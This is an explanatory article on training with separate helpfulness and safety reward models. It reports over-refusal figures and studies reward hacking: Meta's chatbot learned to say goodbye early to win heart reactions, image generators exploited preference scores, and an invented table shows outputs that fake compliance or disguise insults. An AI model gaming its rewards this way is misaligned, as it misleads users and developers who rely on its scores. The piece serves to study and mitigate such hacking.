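Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts and the rate of refusals of harmless ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely. For Airavata 7B, the rates were 40.70% and 11.70%. The two judge models often disagreed about which answers were unsafe, so the correlation is less certain than the refusal rates.

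This suggests that much over-refusal comes from poor judgement, such as when an image service refuses to draw the smuggling game but draws the real smugglers. The preferences in SafeSora also contradicted each other only about as often as they would if they were unrelated. A safety scorer that accounts for context better could reduce both refusals of harmless requests and harmful outputs.

Developers must choose how cautious to make an imperfect scorer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a scorer detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings are false. A less sensitive setting might flag only 50 harmless requests but miss 30 harmful ones instead of 10. A better scorer reduces these errors, but the developer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more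 harmful request.

Dual-use requests, such as the one about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, would remain difficult even if the scorer interpreted every word correctly, because the wording doesn't show the user's purpose. Safe-completions reduce the problem for legitimate users but don't eliminate it.

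## How can training exploit errors in the two rewards?

A reward model that makes few mistakes on ordinary outputs can still fail in training, because training favours the highest-scoring outputs, including those the model overrates. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs contain a flaw that earns an undeserved top score. If a developer generates four outputs for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, about 4% of the kept outputs have the flaw. If the policy learns to reproduce the kept outputs and the process repeats, the share rises to 15% in the second round and 47% in the third.

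With two rewards, the policy can exploit errors in either one or find outputs that both score incorrectly. The table gives invented scores for responses to the request for an eight-line poem mocking a colleague's weight. The combined reward is the product h × s.

| Output | Correct h and s | Scores given | Deserved reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing poem with no insults about the body | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
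| Message that promises a witty poem but contains none | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Demeaning poem disguised as jokes about office chairs | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Rambling 12-line version of the same jokes | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

All three flawed outputs earn more than the teasing poem. Over-refusal is a different problem, because a refusal's high safety score is correct.

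### Text: a chatbot that kept saying goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* documents a case in text generation. Meta combined the helpfulness and safety rewards with a model that predicts heart reactions. The researchers tried three different weights for that model's score and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
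|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% of responses. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to end conversations early. With the highest weight, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The researchers report no visible hacking at the lower weight, but in one of their examples from that version, the model answers a greeting with a farewell. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

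The heart model had looked reliable before it was used in training. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions in live use. But none of those chatbots had been trained on its score, so they had not learned to exploit its errors.

The other two rewards offered little protection. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the responses that the heart model was rewarding. A needless goodbye also doesn't break any safety rule. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, like the gates described earlier, but they did not test this.

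The heart model also conflicted with safety, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores still fell at both weights. The paper's introduction states that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

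### Images: bright colours and distorted objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, none of which concerned safety. One was HPS, the human preference score. Two others measured how well the image matched the prompt: Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a multimodal model. The researchers also combined HPS with the detector.

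Each reward distorted the images differently. Training on HPS made them over-saturated, while training on the fidelity rewards produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. All the runs also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one flawed and one unflawed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the unflawed image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the flawed image a slightly higher score (0.336 against 0.329), and the detector gave both 0.4. Adding these two rewards together would therefore still give the flawed image the higher score.

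Hong and colleagues added a reward, ArtifactReward, to detect such flaws. It prompts a multimodal model with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic errors. It then turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score as AQAScore does, except that a more probable "no" raises the score. They used an automatic procedure and about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording. ArtifactReward scored 80% on the 202 pairs, counting ties as half correct, compared with 68% for the best existing reward.

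The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the 7-billion-parameter generator on WISE, a test of prompts that require general knowledge.

| Training reward | Prompt fidelity | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

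Training on HPS alone made the images more beautiful but less realistic and slightly less faithful. Combining HPS with the detector avoided both losses, and ArtifactReward improved realism further but made the images somewhat less beautiful. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter generator, every reward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings, even though the visible errors remained. GPT-4o may therefore have missed some of the same flaws as the rewards, and its ratings are weaker evidence than the 202 human-labelled pairs.

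### Over-optimising several rewards at once

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the first careful measurement, for a single reward, of the point at which a rising score stops meaning better quality. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. When they optimised a policy too far against the second model, the policy's gold score began to fall.

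*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended this to two rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small, very old language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

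When the model was trained on each reward alone, without a drift penalty, quality rose at first and then fell as the reward kept increasing. The proxy point is the reward value at which quality began to fall. A surface fitted to the results showed quality at different combinations of the two rewards. Quality on this surface peaked at a different combination from the two separate proxy points.

The researchers attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. If two rewards both favour longer replies, for example, raising one also raises the other, so a policy can't move towards one proxy point while keeping the other score fixed. Targets taken from the joint surface also led to better policies than the two separate targets. However, the experiment used only one pair of rewards, so it shows that the joint point can differ but not how it changes with the strength or sign of the correlation.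 Meta's researchers found that heart reactions correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety, so a stopping point found for one pair may not apply to another.

Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as targets. Safe RLHF limits harm but lets the helpfulness reward rise without limit, whereas their most successful method sets a target for every reward:

minimise KL(policy ‖ starting model), subject to average r₁ = θ₁ and average r₂ = θ₂

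θ₁ and θ₂ are the target scores for the two rewards. Training adjusts a weight between −1 and 1 for each reward. A positive weight raises a score that is below its target, and a negative weight lowers one that has overshot. For example, if θ₁ is 0.48 and the average score has reached 0.52, the weight falls and can turn negative, which removes the incentive to keep raising that score.

This method achieved higher quality than a fixed weighted sum and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Quality was lower when the targets were 10% too low, and targets 10% too high allowed over-optimisation. Finding good targets took ten initial training runs. A search that adjusted the targets during a single run also worked well, but the range of useful targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

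The method still needs some measure of the quality that the rewards approximate, such as occasional human ratings. The experiment had no safety reward and no human judges, so its results may not hold for a large model trained for instruction following and safety.

### How accurate are current multimodal reward models?

A less accurate reward model gives the policy more errors to exploit. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested models on 3,725 human-labelled pairs covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the model can choose either output or call a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy, 66.54%, but that average excludes the audio tasks, on which it was not tested.

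Audio generation had the worst results. Six general models averaged 34.75% accuracy, about what guessing among three options would give. When the researchers removed ties, the average was 52.57%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues' own reward model scored 63.99% with ties and 66.41% without them. All the clips came from Tango, an older generator, so accuracy on newer audio may differ. A policy trained on a judge this weak could easily learn to get high scores from it without following the prompt.

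*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers image generation, image editing, mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning about images, with 1,000 pairs for each. Gemini 3 Pro judged about 75% to 80% of pairs correctly, compared with more than 90% for people. The table shows accuracy on image generation.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
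| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |

The researchers removed pairs on which nearly all of the nine judge models agreed, so accuracy would be higher on ordinary pairs. Newer judges are now available. Hu and colleagues consider GPT-4o no longer suitable for evaluating leading multimodal models, which is another reason to be cautious about its ratings in the image-hacking study.

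Neither test has a separate safety task. A few criteria in *Omni-Reward* concern safety. For example, for a question about finding a neighbour's Wi-Fi password, one criterion is that the answer should strongly discourage unethical behaviour. But the results are grouped by medium, so they don't show how well a model judges harm. MJ-Bench does test safety for generated images.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the predecessor of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, also covered safety, but for written answers about images rather than generated pictures. It found that the best models reached 72% overall and that most did poorly on safety. According to figures that Jin and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now out of date, were right on only 58% to 61% of the toxicity pairs.

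*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents a different test from Jin and colleagues' test set of the same name. It tests judges on written answers to questions that combine text, sound and pictures, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 83.81% on its 1,375 pairs does not show how well the model would judge generated sound or pictures.

Even the relevant accuracy figures can overstate how useful a judge is in training:

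- **Similar outputs:** training compares outputs from the same policy. Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12% less often when both outputs came from the same model.
- **Single ratings:** many training methods need a score for each output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 71.60% in Jin and colleagues' tests when comparing two outputs, but 53.30% when rating them one at a time.
- **Mixed criteria:** a judge's general preference can affect its score on a narrow criterion. When the two conflicted in Jin and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell by 26.32% for GPT-4o mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

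The last problem matters especially for separate rewards. If a developer prompts one judge for both scores, a polished but harmful output may receive too high a safety score because the judge's favorable overall assessment affects both scores.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that it is an open question whether a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts the quality of a trained policy. Hu and colleagues found that more accurate judges were also better at choosing the best of several finished outputs. This is only partly reassuring, because choosing among finished outputs doesn't change the policy, while reinforcement learning can keep pushing it towards a judge's errors.

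### Which remedies work?

The simplest check is to score the policy's outputs with a held-out judge, one that training doesn't use. In the image experiments, training on HPS raised the HPS score while measures of prompt fidelity fell, which revealed the problem. But a held-out judge helps only if its errors differ from the reward's. HPS, the detector and ORM work in different ways, yet all three often failed to penalise distorted objects.

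Ensembles have the same limitation. An ensemble scores each output with several reward models for the same quality, and a cautious developer can use the lowest score. If three safety models give a disguised insult 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its safety reward is 0.2. But if all three learned from data without disguised insults, they may all give it 0.9. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language models, which doesn't mean they prevent it. Combining HPS with a detector isn't an ensemble in this sense, because the two measure different qualities and neither can replace the other where it fails.

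Fresh preference data address the errors more directly. The developer collects outputs from the latest policy, has people label them, and retrains the reward models on the labels, as Dai and colleagues did over three rounds of Safe RLHF. This can teach a safety model to recognise disguised insults once they start to appear in the outputs. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. But labelling is slow and expensive, and the policy can learn to exploit new errors after each round.

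Early stopping limits the damage without correcting the reward, a criticism that *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* makes for image generators. With two rewards, there may also be no stopping point that suits both. If instruction following starts to suffer after 1,000 steps and the safety model remains useful until 3,000, stopping at 1,000 gives up some safety and stopping at 3,000 damages instruction following. Setting a separate target for each reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues do, avoids this, but the developer has to find the targets first.

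Human checks can reveal patterns that no existing score measures. Meta's researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading responses, then counted the word "bye" to measure the problem. They had already checked length, a common target of reward hacking, and found that it changed by no more than 2%. They acknowledge that reading responses by hand is hard to scale and can miss subtle changes. Gao and colleagues note that annotators can also be fooled into choosing an output that only appears to do what they want.

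No single remedy is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. With two rewards, people should judge instruction following and safety separately, using outputs from the latest policy. A random sample shows how common a problem is, but the highest-scoring outputs also need checking because exploited errors tend to be concentrated among them.

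### Does keeping the scores separate help to detect hacking?

Separate scores help detect when training exploits one reward, if doing so lowers the other. In Meta's experiment, heart reactions rose while the helpfulness score fell by 16%, a drop that a single combined score could have hidden.

Two rising scores are harder to interpret. They may mean that the policy is improving, or that it has found outputs both models overrate, like the rambling poem in the first table. A developer can distinguish the two by comparing each training score with human judgements of the same quality:

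| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average instruction-following reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following, rated by people | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Average safety reward | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Safety, rated by people | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In this invented example, the gain in instruction following is mostly real, but the policy is exploiting the safety model, so the developer knows to retrain only that model. With a single score for overall quality, people's ratings might still reveal a problem, but the developer would have to investigate to find its cause.

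Separate reward models can still share errors if they start from the same language model or learn from similar data. Meta built its policy and all three of its reward models on versions of Llama 3. Using different base models and annotators might make shared errors less likely, but none of these experiments tested whether doing so makes reward hacking easier to detect.
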